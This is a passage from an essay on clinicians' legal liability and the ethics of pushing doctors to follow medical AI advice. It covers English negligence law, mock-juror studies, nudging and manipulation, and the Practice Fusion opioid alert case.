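A patient who sues a clinician for negligence over a decision made with the help of software has to prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent clinician, and injured her as a result. A doctor can therefore make the wrong decision without being negligent, provided they took reasonable care. If a doctor's carelessness harms no one, it may never lead to a claim.

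The software's advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow or override it, which gives four combinations. For the endocrinologist using the thyroid software, they would probably work out as follows.

| Advice | Clinician | Effect on the patient | What negligence law would probably make of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Suitable care | No claim, unless she failed to mention a risk that then caused harm |
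| Right | Overrides | A missed cancer or a needless biopsy | A claim is likely if the harm is serious. She has to defend her judgement, and the record shows that the software was right |
| Wrong | Follows | A missed cancer or a needless biopsy | A claim is possible. Following a recommended tool is a good defence, unless she ignored signs that it was wrong |
| Wrong | Overrides | Suitable care | No claim, because the decision injured nobody |

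Patients don't sue when a doctor's override spares them a needless biopsy, so the doctor gets no legal credit for it. Her legal risk depends on how courts treat harm that results from following a wrong recommendation or overriding a correct one. In England and Wales, this is still largely guesswork. Phillips (2026) points out in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that there is no body of case law applying negligence to medical AI.

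### How English courts would judge the doctor

English courts rely mainly on two cases to decide whether a doctor was negligent. In *Bolam* (1957), doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and he was severely injured. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions, and the hospital won. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a practice that many doctors share.

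Under *Bolam* alone, a doctor could override even excellent software without being found negligent if enough respected colleagues would do the same. *Bolitho* lets the patient argue that those colleagues' practice is outdated. Courts have already used it to question doctors' decisions not to use an available diagnostic technology when a small chance of serious harm made those decisions indefensible.

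Some scholars think the law will eventually require doctors to use superior machines, as Froomkin and colleagues predicted for American malpractice law in 2019. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that in England better statistics alone create no duty to use the software or to defer to it. A high average accuracy doesn't tell a doctor how likely the software is to be wrong about the patient in front of her. It can also hide poor results for a minority, who would then be worse off so that everyone else could get better care.

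Berz also argues, less convincingly, that software that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the particular doctor before the court. But English courts compare a doctor with a reasonably competent member of her specialty, whatever her own abilities. The argument would mainly help an unusually skilled doctor, who could say she had good reason to prefer her own judgement.

Berz thinks a duty to follow the software could arise if three conditions hold:

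- the doctor can lawfully use the tool for this patient;
- a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the NHS, has endorsed it;
- the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation.

Even then, overriding the tool would not automatically be negligent, but the doctor would have to give a reason, such as a feature of the patient's case or a known limitation of the tool. Unease alone would not justify leaving the tool unused, and a similar standard would presumably apply to overriding it. This could be hard on an experienced doctor who correctly senses that something is wrong but can't say what.

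The third condition relies on tools such as the highlighted images that did little, if anything, to protect clinicians from biased advice in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. A hospital could therefore meet the condition without making its doctors better at recognising bad recommendations.

Berz also considers a doctor who follows wrong advice. A tool for detecting brain tumours fails to flag one, the doctor investigates no further, and the patient suffers irreversible harm. If NICE recommended the tool, the doctor has probably acted reasonably. The recommendation protects her less if she used the tool outside its intended purpose, if nobody had validated it for patients like this one, or if symptoms and other tests pointed to a tumour. When a mistake could be fatal, she may have a duty to investigate further simply because the output has no discernible reason.

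Dr Costa approves each scan in about four seconds, so she would find it hard to show that she looked for such signs. But a patient would still have to prove that a proper look would probably have changed the outcome. If the scan would have misled any competent endocrinologist, her haste did not cause the injury.

A court may also hold missing records against whoever should have kept them. In *Keefe*, an employer had not taken required noise measurements, so the court viewed the evidence of a worker with damaged hearing more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court would not treat a missing call log the same way, because nobody had a duty to preserve it. Berz expects the same reasoning to apply to hospitals that delete an AI system's outputs or don't record how the doctor responded.

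Berz wants doctors to record how they reached a decision, whether they accepted, modified or rejected the software's output. If a hospital asks for reasons only when a doctor overrides the software, following it becomes the quicker choice, and a patient harmed by wrong advice has less evidence of how the decision was made.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether a doctor was negligent, after hearing experts hired by each side. Legal scholars once expected this system to discourage doctors from following AI. If a doctor gave an unusual treatment because the software recommended it and the patient was harmed, the doctor could be faulted for departing from standard care.

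*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany, where a court-appointed medical expert's opinion often decides the case. The later study analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

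Each participant read about Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Ella came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

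Tacconelli and colleagues compare doctors who accepted the advice with doctors who rejected it. Grouping the same average ratings by the dose Ella received shows more clearly how much difference the software's support made.

| Dose Ella received | AI's recommendation | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
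| Non-standard | The same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | The other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the figure of 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a slip.)

Among Americans, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.29. Americans therefore judged a doctor who gave the standard treatment less reasonable if the AI had recommended something else. German physicians seemed to value the AI's support mainly when the doctor departed from standard care, while German adults seemed to value it only when the doctor gave standard care.

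The old worry about following AI seems exaggerated, but the results suggest that a doctor who overrides the software may look worse for it, even when she does what the guidelines recommend. The effect is modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so most doctors in these stories seemed fairly reasonable to participants. Participants read a short description alone, without witnesses or other jurors to argue with. The analysis excluded almost half of the American volunteers because they didn't finish or failed attention checks.

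In a radiology experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues found that mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if AI had spotted the abnormality that the radiologist missed. The team's next paper, *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (Nature Health, March 2026), examined whether the radiologist's way of working could reduce this risk.

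Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on 282 mock jurors who considered a hypothetical malpractice case in which the radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after. About 75% of jurors found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53% after the double reading. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point gap would run from roughly 11 to 33 points. The paper concludes that the way a clinician uses AI affects how people judge her liability.

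The jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent view, even though the double reading did not improve the patient's outcome and missing an abnormality twice is arguably worse than missing it once. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. This explanation fits the case poorly, because the radiologist rejected the machine's flag. Jurors may instead have thought that a radiologist who looked only once, after seeing the flag, had dismissed it too quickly.

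A second reading takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether it would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. Still, a hospital that wants to reduce its doctors' legal risk could use second readings instead of telling doctors to agree with the software.

### Defensive deference

Doctors sometimes order a test mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit, a practice known as defensive medicine. A doctor can follow software for the same reason, as Dr Brandt did when she ordered a biopsy of a nodule she still thought was a cyst. Her behaviour could be called defensive deference, although, strictly speaking, she complied without deferring.

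Suppose a doctor thinks there is a probability *q* that the software is wrong. Let *O* be the legal cost she expects if she overrides right advice, and *F* the legal cost she expects if she follows wrong advice. If she only wants to protect herself, she overrides when *qF* is greater than (1 − *q*)*O*, which means when

*q* > *O*/(*O* + *F*).

If a mistaken override would hurt a clinician three times as much as following wrong advice, she overrides only when she is more than 75% sure that the software is wrong. But if both mistakes would harm the patient equally, the patient would want her to override whenever she is more than 50% sure. When she is between 50% and 75% sure, she follows advice that she believes is probably wrong, even if no manager has set a target or required a longer form for overrides.

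Doctors may not see their legal risk this way. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten American physicians about an imaginary tool that recommended drugs and doses. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Most said they would completely ignore the tool if it disagreed with them, because following it might increase their liability. In terms of the formula, they thought *F* was larger than *O*. All ten also worried that physicians would come to rely on the tool uncritically, particularly when busy.

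*It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 19 interviews, which appear to include the same ten. One interviewee said, "It's my license that's on the line, not the AI's." One physician had testified in a malpractice case where a doctor was liable for harm caused by following a colleague's advice instead of the guidelines. The physician thought AI advice would be no better an excuse. Others didn't know whether a click or a comment in the software could become evidence against them, which made some reluctant to report the software's mistakes.

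These physicians may be misjudging their risk. The juror experiments suggest that agreeing with AI is often safer for them than disagreeing, and Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research in which physicians misunderstood their legal risk but still changed their practice because of it. The interviews can't show how common such views are, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and the tool was imaginary. But if doctors come to believe what the experiments suggest, the fear of being sued that now leads them to ignore the software could lead them to obey it.

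A hospital could also make this change by writing the software's recommendations into its own guidelines. Several of the physicians said they would feel safer following AI if their hospital's policy supported it. In England, endorsement by NICE could have a similar effect, since it would give doctors a defence for following the tool and require them to explain why if they override it. That is sensible if the endorsement rests on good evidence, but it makes the people who decide what to endorse responsible for many later decisions.

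### The nearest human absorbs the blame

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even though she had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash so that the force doesn't reach the people inside. Here, though, the human protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

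*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the legal version of this problem. Just as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine, a clinician can draw legal liability away from the people who made and bought the software. In one example, a program recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician may not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation may make her doubt her own judgement. If she follows the recommendation and the patient is harmed, she may still be legally responsible.

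They compare her to the driver of a car with automated steering. They report that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. The driver had agreed to take over when necessary but had no time to do so. Dr Costa has somewhat longer for each scan, but her position is similar if her hospital expects her to catch errors at that speed.

Patients have practical reasons to sue the clinician, even if they blame the software. To win a case against the developer, a patient usually has to find and prove a defect in a complex program, which takes expensive experts. Proving that a doctor acted carelessly is easier. The doctor's employer is then liable for the negligence, a rule called vicarious liability, so the patient can be confident of being paid. The doctor or hospital could try to recover some of the money from the developer, but would also have to prove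 the developer liable, and the contract with the developer may rule out such a claim.

The term "liability sink" is therefore slightly misleading about money. A doctor employed by a hospital may pay nothing herself, but vicarious liability still requires a finding that she was at fault. She also has to live with the harm to her patient. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in such incidents can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and they expect this to be worse if nobody can explain what the AI got wrong.

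People may feel less responsible when software leaves them little choice, even if others still blame them. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software either let them choose from all six possible actions or disabled all but four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

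Participants who could take only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those who could choose from two, four or six, but they didn't hold the developer more responsible. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups. The one-action group also made more successful decisions in the first nine emergencies than any other group, so the only restriction that improved safety also reduced participants' sense of responsibility.

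The participants were non-experts flying a simulated drone, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. But it suggests that when a hospital leaves a doctor with nothing to do but approve an output, she may stop feeling that the decision is hers, while her patient's lawyer still treats it as hers. Inducing her to comply and then leaving her with the blame seems unfair, whatever it does for accuracy.

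### Should someone else be liable?

In 2026, Medical Protection called for law reform. Phillips quotes its warning that doctors risk a negligence claim if they reject sound AI advice and risk becoming a liability sink if they follow bad advice. Medical Protection defends doctors, so it has an interest in reducing their liability, but it is right that there is a gap in the law.

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product can be liable even if nobody was careless. Software supplied without hardware doesn't seem to count as a product, although this isn't fully settled. A patient might therefore be able to claim under the Act if a faulty thyroid algorithm came installed in an ultrasound machine, but not if the hospital had downloaded the same algorithm. Courts look for defects at the time of supply, so even for the machine, the Act may not cover a later update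 that made the software worse. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, include software and make some defects easier to prove.

Other proposals would share the cost more widely. Lawton and colleagues describe a suggestion by Smith and Fotheringham that clinicians and developers pay into a common insurance scheme for harm caused by AI. Berz mentions dividing liability according to each party's contribution, or compensating patients without proof of fault, in areas where establishing who caused the harm is nearly impossible. The American Medical Association has said that when AI makes a diagnosis by itself, a clinician who couldn't comfortably make that diagnosis shouldn't bear full liability for it. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving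 AI, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

There are good reasons to keep clinicians liable for some mistakes. A doctor may be the only person who can notice that the software has analysed the wrong patient's scan, and the risk of a claim gives her a reason to check. She and her hospital are also easier to find than a developer, who may be bankrupt or in another country. Phillips adds that negligence law is flexible enough to hold several parties to account, including a hospital that deployed a tool irresponsibly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its effectiveness. Berz argues that a clinician must also be ready to justify her decisions in terms others can understand.

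The reasons for holding a doctor liable apply only to mistakes she had a fair chance of preventing. Making her liable for a hidden flaw in the training data won't help her find it. Doing so could even reduce safety, because a developer that expects doctors to take the blame has less reason to look for the flaw.

Protecting doctors in the wrong way could also increase defensive deference. Suppose a new law exempted doctors from liability for following approved software. In the formula above, *F* would fall to zero, and a doctor who cared only about her legal risk would follow the software even if she were almost certain it was wrong. To avoid this, the law would have to protect doctors who override the software for good reasons at least as well as doctors who follow it.

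Making the hospital answer for its own decisions avoids much of this problem. The hospital chooses the software, decides how many scans each doctor reads, and can check the tool's results across thousands of patients. English law already allows claims against hospitals for systemic negligence, such as failing to train staff properly, but Lawton and colleagues think claims against individual clinicians are easier to prove. If one of Dr Costa's patients sues for a missed cancer, the hospital may pay whether the fault was hers or its own. But if the patient wins by proving only that Dr Costa was careless, the court may never have to decide whether it was reasonable to give her 200 scans a day.

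## When is it wrong to induce compliance in an expert?

A hospital that pushes its doctors to follow software may be helping its patients. The doctors may be rejecting good advice, and the patients who suffer for it never agreed to accept worse treatment so that their doctor could stay independent. Anyone who thinks this pressure is wrong has to explain what could matter more than better treatment.

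### The case for pushing

There is good evidence that clinicians reject sound advice. The physicians who answered dermatology questions with CORA would have made 36 fewer errors by copying it, and clinicians in the Kenyan trial seem to have left much useful advice unused. A manager could therefore argue:

1. A physician's professional freedom exists for the benefit of her patients.
2. For some decisions, patients would do better if physicians followed the software more often.
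3. The hospital can bring this about at little cost to anyone.
4. So the hospital may do it, and perhaps ought to.

The first premise is the Tübingen paper's view of professional autonomy. If that view is right, a doctor can't object to being pushed to comply merely because she dislikes it. Suppose a prompt on her screen stops her from prescribing a useless antibiotic. She may feel patronised, but her patient avoids the side effects, and it would be odd to think her annoyance matters more.

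Hospitals already act on this argument. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters choices, without removing options or making them much costlier. The default that raised generic prescribing at the University of Pennsylvania was a nudge, and the same health system has a Nudge Unit, which *Nudges, Pushes, and the Ethical Challenge of Behavioral Architecture*, in the AMA Journal of Ethics, describes as the first behavioural design team inside a health system. Few people think the generic default wronged anyone. A critic who accepts it has to explain why a default that makes doctors follow good software is different.

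A hospital can't avoid influencing its doctors through the design of its screens, because some option has to come first and some box has to start out ticked or empty. Defenders of nudges argue that the hospital might therefore as well choose the arrangement that helps patients. This is a weak argument on its own, because the hospital still needs a good reason, such as better treatment, to influence doctors in a particular direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Jones, who can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway train on his way to a job interview, but isn't therefore entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

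Some doctors might ask to be pushed to comply. A department whose doctors know they get careless late in the day could vote for a default that protects patients from that carelessness.

### Does expertise make influence easier to justify?

Most writing about nudges has someone else in mind. Shang, Xiong and colleagues, in *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges*, reviewed 23 studies on the ethics of nudging in healthcare, and most of them dealt with members of the public deciding about things like vaccines, smoking or organ donation. Only a few, such as those on antibiotic stewardship and infection control in hospitals, seem to concern what clinicians do. (The review's text and its table disagree about which countries the studies came from, so its counts deserve some caution.)

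Nudging experts avoids one of the main objections to nudging the public, which is that it is paternalistic. If a cafeteria puts the salad at eye level, a diner can say that her lunch is her own business, but an endocrinologist can't say this about a patient's biopsy. Expertise also makes some kinds of influence fairer, because a specialist can check a claim about thyroid nodules that would overwhelm a patient, and she has accepted a duty to follow good evidence.

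But a familiar defence of nudging also fails when the person nudged is a doctor. A diner nudged into eating salad gets the benefit herself, and she may well approve if she later finds out about the arrangement. When a hospital nudges a doctor into ordering a biopsy, it is the patient who has the biopsy, and the doctor's approval doesn't count as the patient's.

The doctor's job also makes it harder to justify inducing her to comply. A salad is just as healthy if the diner chose it without thinking, but a second opinion is worthless if the doctor didn't think about the case, because the patient needed her judgment. Unlike the diner, the doctor also has to answer for her decision if a biopsy goes wrong.

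Expertise makes it easier to justify giving someone reasons, or steering her on matters where her judgement adds little, such as whether to prescribe a brand-name drug or its generic. But it makes it harder to justify any influence that works by getting her to judge less, at least when her judgement is supposed to protect the patient. Ploug and Holm suggest something similar about patients in *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context*. They argue that existing views on nudging don't protect patients' autonomy well enough in the clinic, and that nudging and informed consent are valuable in different domains.

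People who nudge others may misjudge how harmless the nudge is. *Nudging in the clinic* (2019), an experiment published in the Journal of Medical Ethics, found that doctors and patients differ significantly in their ethical attitudes to nudges in clinical care, and that people's attitudes depend strongly on whose point of view they take. It concludes that public support for nudges is weaker evidence than it seems, and that doctors may underestimate how much nudges can damage informed consent and trust. The experiment was about doctors nudging patients, but a manager who nudges doctors is in the same position as those doctors. If her new default seems harmless to her, she should still ask the doctors, and some patients, what they think of it.

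### Deceiving the doctor

If software displays "80% confident" when the hospital knows the true figure is 60%, the hospital is deceiving the doctor. Deceiving people is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it, so the hospital wrongs her unless it has one.

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that inflated numbers made people more accurate on average. They suggest seeing the inflation as a nudge that helps people understand what a probability means. On this view, the inflated number is a little like a clock that someone sets five minutes fast to be on time.

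A person who sets her clock fast knows she has done it, but the doctor doesn't know that the number was adjusted. She also uses it for more than deciding whether to agree. She may repeat it to the patient, compare it with a blood test, or rely on it when deciding whether to order another scan. Because the designers tuned the number to produce one reaction, it will mislead her whenever she uses it for anything else. Mary's doctor told her that the network put her risk of breast cancer at 92%. Mary would have based a decision about her body on a number chosen for its effect on her doctor.

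A doctor who discovers the trick also has reason to doubt the hospital's honest numbers.

### Manipulating the doctor

A hospital can steer a doctor improperly without telling her anything false, and people often call this manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what the word means, and which hospital practices count as manipulation depends on the definition.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her own choice. Deception is one way to do this. Susser and colleagues think the cafeteria's salad trick is plausibly manipulative, but that nutrition labels aren't, because they help people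 reflect. They also think a manipulative nudge can be justified if it does enough good.

Robert Noggle thinks that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he tried to explain what trickery and pressure have in common, since both seem manipulative but only trickery needs to be hidden. In the more recent version he describes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, the victim of trickery acquires a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt, and the victim of manipulative pressure acts against her better judgement.

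Suppose that overriding the thyroid software requires a ten-minute form. At the end of a long clinic, a doctor believes that her patient doesn't need a biopsy and that sparing him one is worth the ten minutes, but she accepts the flag anyway. Susser and colleagues' account doesn't count the form as manipulation, because it was in plain view, but Noggle's does if the hospital relied on her giving in. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this practice "sludge", which means making an action harder than it needs to be so that fewer people will do it.

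The accounts can also disagree in the other direction, as with a hidden default that steers doctors towards the best treatment and leaves them with no false beliefs. Susser and colleagues would probably call this default manipulative, because it exploits doctors' inertia without their noticing. Noggle would find it hard to call it manipulative unless he could identify a mistake it led them to make.

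It also matters whose standards define a mistake. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, discusses a version of Noggle's view that depends on the influencer. In an early form of it, the result counts as a mistake only if it is faulty by the influencer's own standards. A manager who sincerely but wrongly believes the software is always right would then not be manipulating her doctors, however badly she misled them. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard.

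The common explanation of why manipulating a doctor is wrong, that it takes away her autonomy, has two problems. First, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that whether manipulation reduces autonomy is a question for experiments. Second, a doctor's professional autonomy matters mainly because it helps her patients, so if manipulating her helps them more, she seems to have little reason to object.

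A better answer is that patients need the hospital's doctor to decide based on facts about them, so inducing compliance is wrong when it stops her decision from responding to those facts. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it works. If the hospital makes the doctor's decision depend on which box was already ticked, the decision no longer responds to facts about the patient, even if it happens to be right. The patient can therefore object as well as the doctor.

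Software can come to steer doctors toward compliance without anyone intending it. A company could let its software try out different screens and keep whichever one led doctors to accept the most recommendations. After a few months it might settle on a faint grey override button, even though no designer decided to hide the button. Michael Klenk thinks that manipulation consists in not caring whether an influence gives people real reasons. His account covers this case, because a company that measures only acceptance has shown that it doesn't care whether its screens give doctors such reasons.

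### Telling patients that a human decided

A hospital could be completely open with its doctors and still mislead everyone else.

1. The hospital tells patients and regulators that a doctor makes each decision.
2. They rely on this, for instance when a patient agrees to surgery or a regulator asks for less evidence about the software.
3. The hospital has arranged matters so that the doctor almost always does what the software recommends, whatever she thinks of the case.
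4. So the hospital has given them a false belief about something that matters to them.

The hospital can answer that its statement is true, because a doctor did sign and she could have refused. Many other things influence doctors, including guidelines, habit and what their friends prescribe, and hospitals don't list those for patients either.

The statement "a doctor reviews every result" can be true and still mislead patients, and the hospital may intend it to. A patient who hears it will imagine a doctor looking at her scan and deciding independently what it shows. A rule that punishes every override makes that picture false. Guidelines don't, because a doctor who follows one still has to decide whether it fits the patient. If the hospital's managers would be embarrassed to print the override policy in the leaflet they give to patients, they probably know that the leaflet is misleading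 without it.

The hospital can easily fix this by telling patients the truth. They may not mind, particularly if the software is very good.

### Leaving the doctor with the blame

It is fair to blame someone for a choice only if she had a fair chance to choose otherwise. A hospital that deliberately makes it difficult for a doctor to override the AI's advice reduces that chance. If the hospital then lets her take all the blame for following wrong advice, it treats her unfairly.

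But a nudge by definition leaves every option open, so it doesn't excuse a careless doctor. We don't excuse a cashier for stealing just because the till was easy to open, and doctors are supposed to be better than most people at resisting carelessness.

The comparison would be closer if the cashier's employer had left the till open so that the money would be stolen. More than one party can also be to blame. Suppose 100 doctors see the same borderline nodule on the same screen. Without a pre-filled order, 30 would request a biopsy, and with it, 50 do. The hospital has caused about 20 extra biopsies and could have predicted this. Yet none of the 50 doctors can prove that she was one of the 20, and each will look as if she simply made a decision. Every doctor may be somewhat at fault, but only the hospital could see the whole pattern, so it should accept responsibility for the extra biopsies.

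Unlike the other wrongs, the hospital can remedy this one afterwards. If it pays for the harm and says publicly that its design contributed, it has not left the doctor to suffer for it, though it may still have been wrong to push the doctor to comply.

### Serving a seller

Patients trust a doctor's recommendation because they think it is meant for their benefit. If a company designs the doctor's software to sell its product, it uses that trust for its own purposes, and usually neither doctor nor patient knows.

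One objection is that companies sell nearly everything in medicine. If a vaccine manufacturer pays for a reminder and more children get a vaccine they need, it seems fussy to complain about who paid.

The reminder is good only because the manufacturer's interest happens to match the children's. When the two differ, the manufacturer still has a reason to keep the reminder running, and the doctor has no way of knowing that they differ. The clearest example so far is an American company that cited a vaccine programme like this one when it asked a drug maker for money.

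### Practice Fusion's opioid alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors its electronic record software for free and earned part of its income from drug companies that paid for alerts. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, describes how the company sold one of these alerts to a maker of extended-release opioids. These are strong, addictive painkillers that release the drug slowly. Reuters identified the buyer, called "Pharma Co. X" in the statement, as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020).

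The two companies began talking in 2013. One early idea, which they dropped, was to help doctors check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. By 2015 doctors had become more cautious about opioids and were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered the drug maker a way to counteract this. It proposed targeting patients who had never taken opioids and patients on shorter-acting ones. An employee estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 extra patients and about $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. He told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

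Practice Fusion also offered to include a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. According to an internal email, the drug maker's product managers had no interest in the study: "For them, this was all about marketing." Under the $959,700 contract, which began in March 2016, the project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of the drug maker's own products.

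Two weeks later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It recommended other treatments over opioids and, for patients who did start opioids, beginning with the immediate-release kind. People working on the alert at both companies read the guideline and left its recommendations out. The drug maker's marketing staff helped design the alert and had extended-release opioids included in its list of treatments. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved that change despite having no experience of treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

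The system went live in July 2016. The first alert prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient had two scores of 4 or more within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second alert suggested a longer pain questionnaire. The third instructed the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu. The menu listed "Opioid Therapy", with extended-release drugs in brackets, as an equal option alongside physical therapy, ordinary painkillers and referral to a specialist. The opioid option appeared even for patients whose pain was not severe and who had never taken an opioid.

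By the end of November the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits. By Practice Fusion's own figures, pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share for any of the treatments it compared. Those patients may have been in worse pain to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the drugs worked less well. A lawyer for the drug maker considered pausing the programme, but it continued until spring 2019. By then the alerts had appeared about 230 million times.

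Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. This comparison alone is weak evidence that the alerts caused the difference, because doctors with more patients in pain would also see more alerts. But Practice Fusion admitted that the alert led to additional prescriptions, and in December 2016 it showed the drug maker figures describing a general shift towards these drugs.

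In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, this was the first criminal case against a vendor of electronic health records. The company admitted taking illegal payments for the opioid alert. The settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, but the claims about those are only allegations. Practice Fusion had to publish documents about its conduct and get an independent body's approval for any future sponsored alert.

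The alerts described in the statement followed simple rules about pain scores, though the case is often presented as one about AI. The menu didn't need to contain a false sentence or remove any options to deceive doctors. A doctor could choose physical therapy with one click and without penalty. The layout was deceptive because a plain list suggests that the items on it are comparable. Doctors could see that opioids were on the menu but not why, so the influence was hidden in roughly Susser and colleagues' sense. It also fits Noggle's account, since it led doctors to treat a last resort as an ordinary choice.

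Zimmerman, in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, proposes separating drug companies from the people who design this software. That would prevent another case like Practice Fusion, but it wouldn't constrain every seller. The maker of a diagnostic tool wants hospitals to renew their contracts, and a tool whose advice doctors usually accept is easier to sell. The maker can therefore profit from making the tool's advice more persuasive without taking a payment from a third party, so American anti-kickback law wouldn't apply.

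### Six ways to get a biopsy

Suppose a hospital's thyroid software is more accurate than its endocrinologists, who override it too often. The hospital has no financial interest in biopsies and only wants patients to do better. It considers six ways to get the doctors to comply.

A hospital could **give doctors a true and relevant reason** to comply. For example, a colleague could review each doctor's past overrides every month and tell her how they turned out. If 41 of her last 50 were mistakes, she will probably override less, and she should. But the feedback could mislead her if the hospital showed her the 41 mistakes and not the nine patients she protected. A hospital could also ask doctors to make a public commitment. In a small trial published in 2014, Meeker and colleagues had clinicians sign a letter about avoiding unnecessary antibiotics and hung it in their examination rooms. Inappropriate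 prescribing fell by about 20 percentage points relative to the control group, and the method hid nothing from doctors or patients.

The hospital could also **fill in the biopsy order and tell the doctors why**, letting them delete it with one click. Navathe, Lee and Liao (2019), in *How to Overcome Clinicians' Resistance to Nudges*, recommend this openness because doctors resent nudges that managers impose without involving them. They say open nudges can work as well as hidden ones. Their article gives no data for this, but if it is true, there is little excuse for hiding a nudge. Still, knowing why the order is there won't necessarily stop a tired doctor from accepting it when the flag is wrong. A disclosed default would be reasonable for generic drugs, where a wrong default seldom hurts anyone, but it is doubtful for biopsies.

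Next, the hospital could **inflate the software's confidence**. Suppose that over 1,000 cases this leads doctors to correct 30 more of their own mistakes and accept 10 more of the software's mistakes, so that a net 20 more patients get the right decision. The 10 who are worse off might complain that their doctors acted on a false number, but the hospital has a strong answer, because before anyone knew who the 10 would be, the inflated numbers gave every patient a better chance of the right decision.

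That answer works only if the hospital can't get the same benefit honestly, and it hasn't tried to. It could replace the percentage with a label such as "strong recommendation", tell doctors how it chose the label, and see whether they improve as much. Until it has tried this, the deception is unnecessary. It is also risky, because Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't include clinicians in their tests.

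A fourth option is to **attach a persuasive explanation that isn't the real one**. For example, a doctor reads that the software flagged a nodule because of its irregular edge, when the flag actually depended on which scanner took the image. This is worse than inflated confidence, even if both raise average accuracy by the same amount, though it can seem more innocent because the edge may really be irregular. A doctor who doubts the flag will look at the edge, find it slightly uneven, and take this as confirmation, so the false explanation misdirects the check that might have revealed the error. She will then repeat that explanation to the patient.

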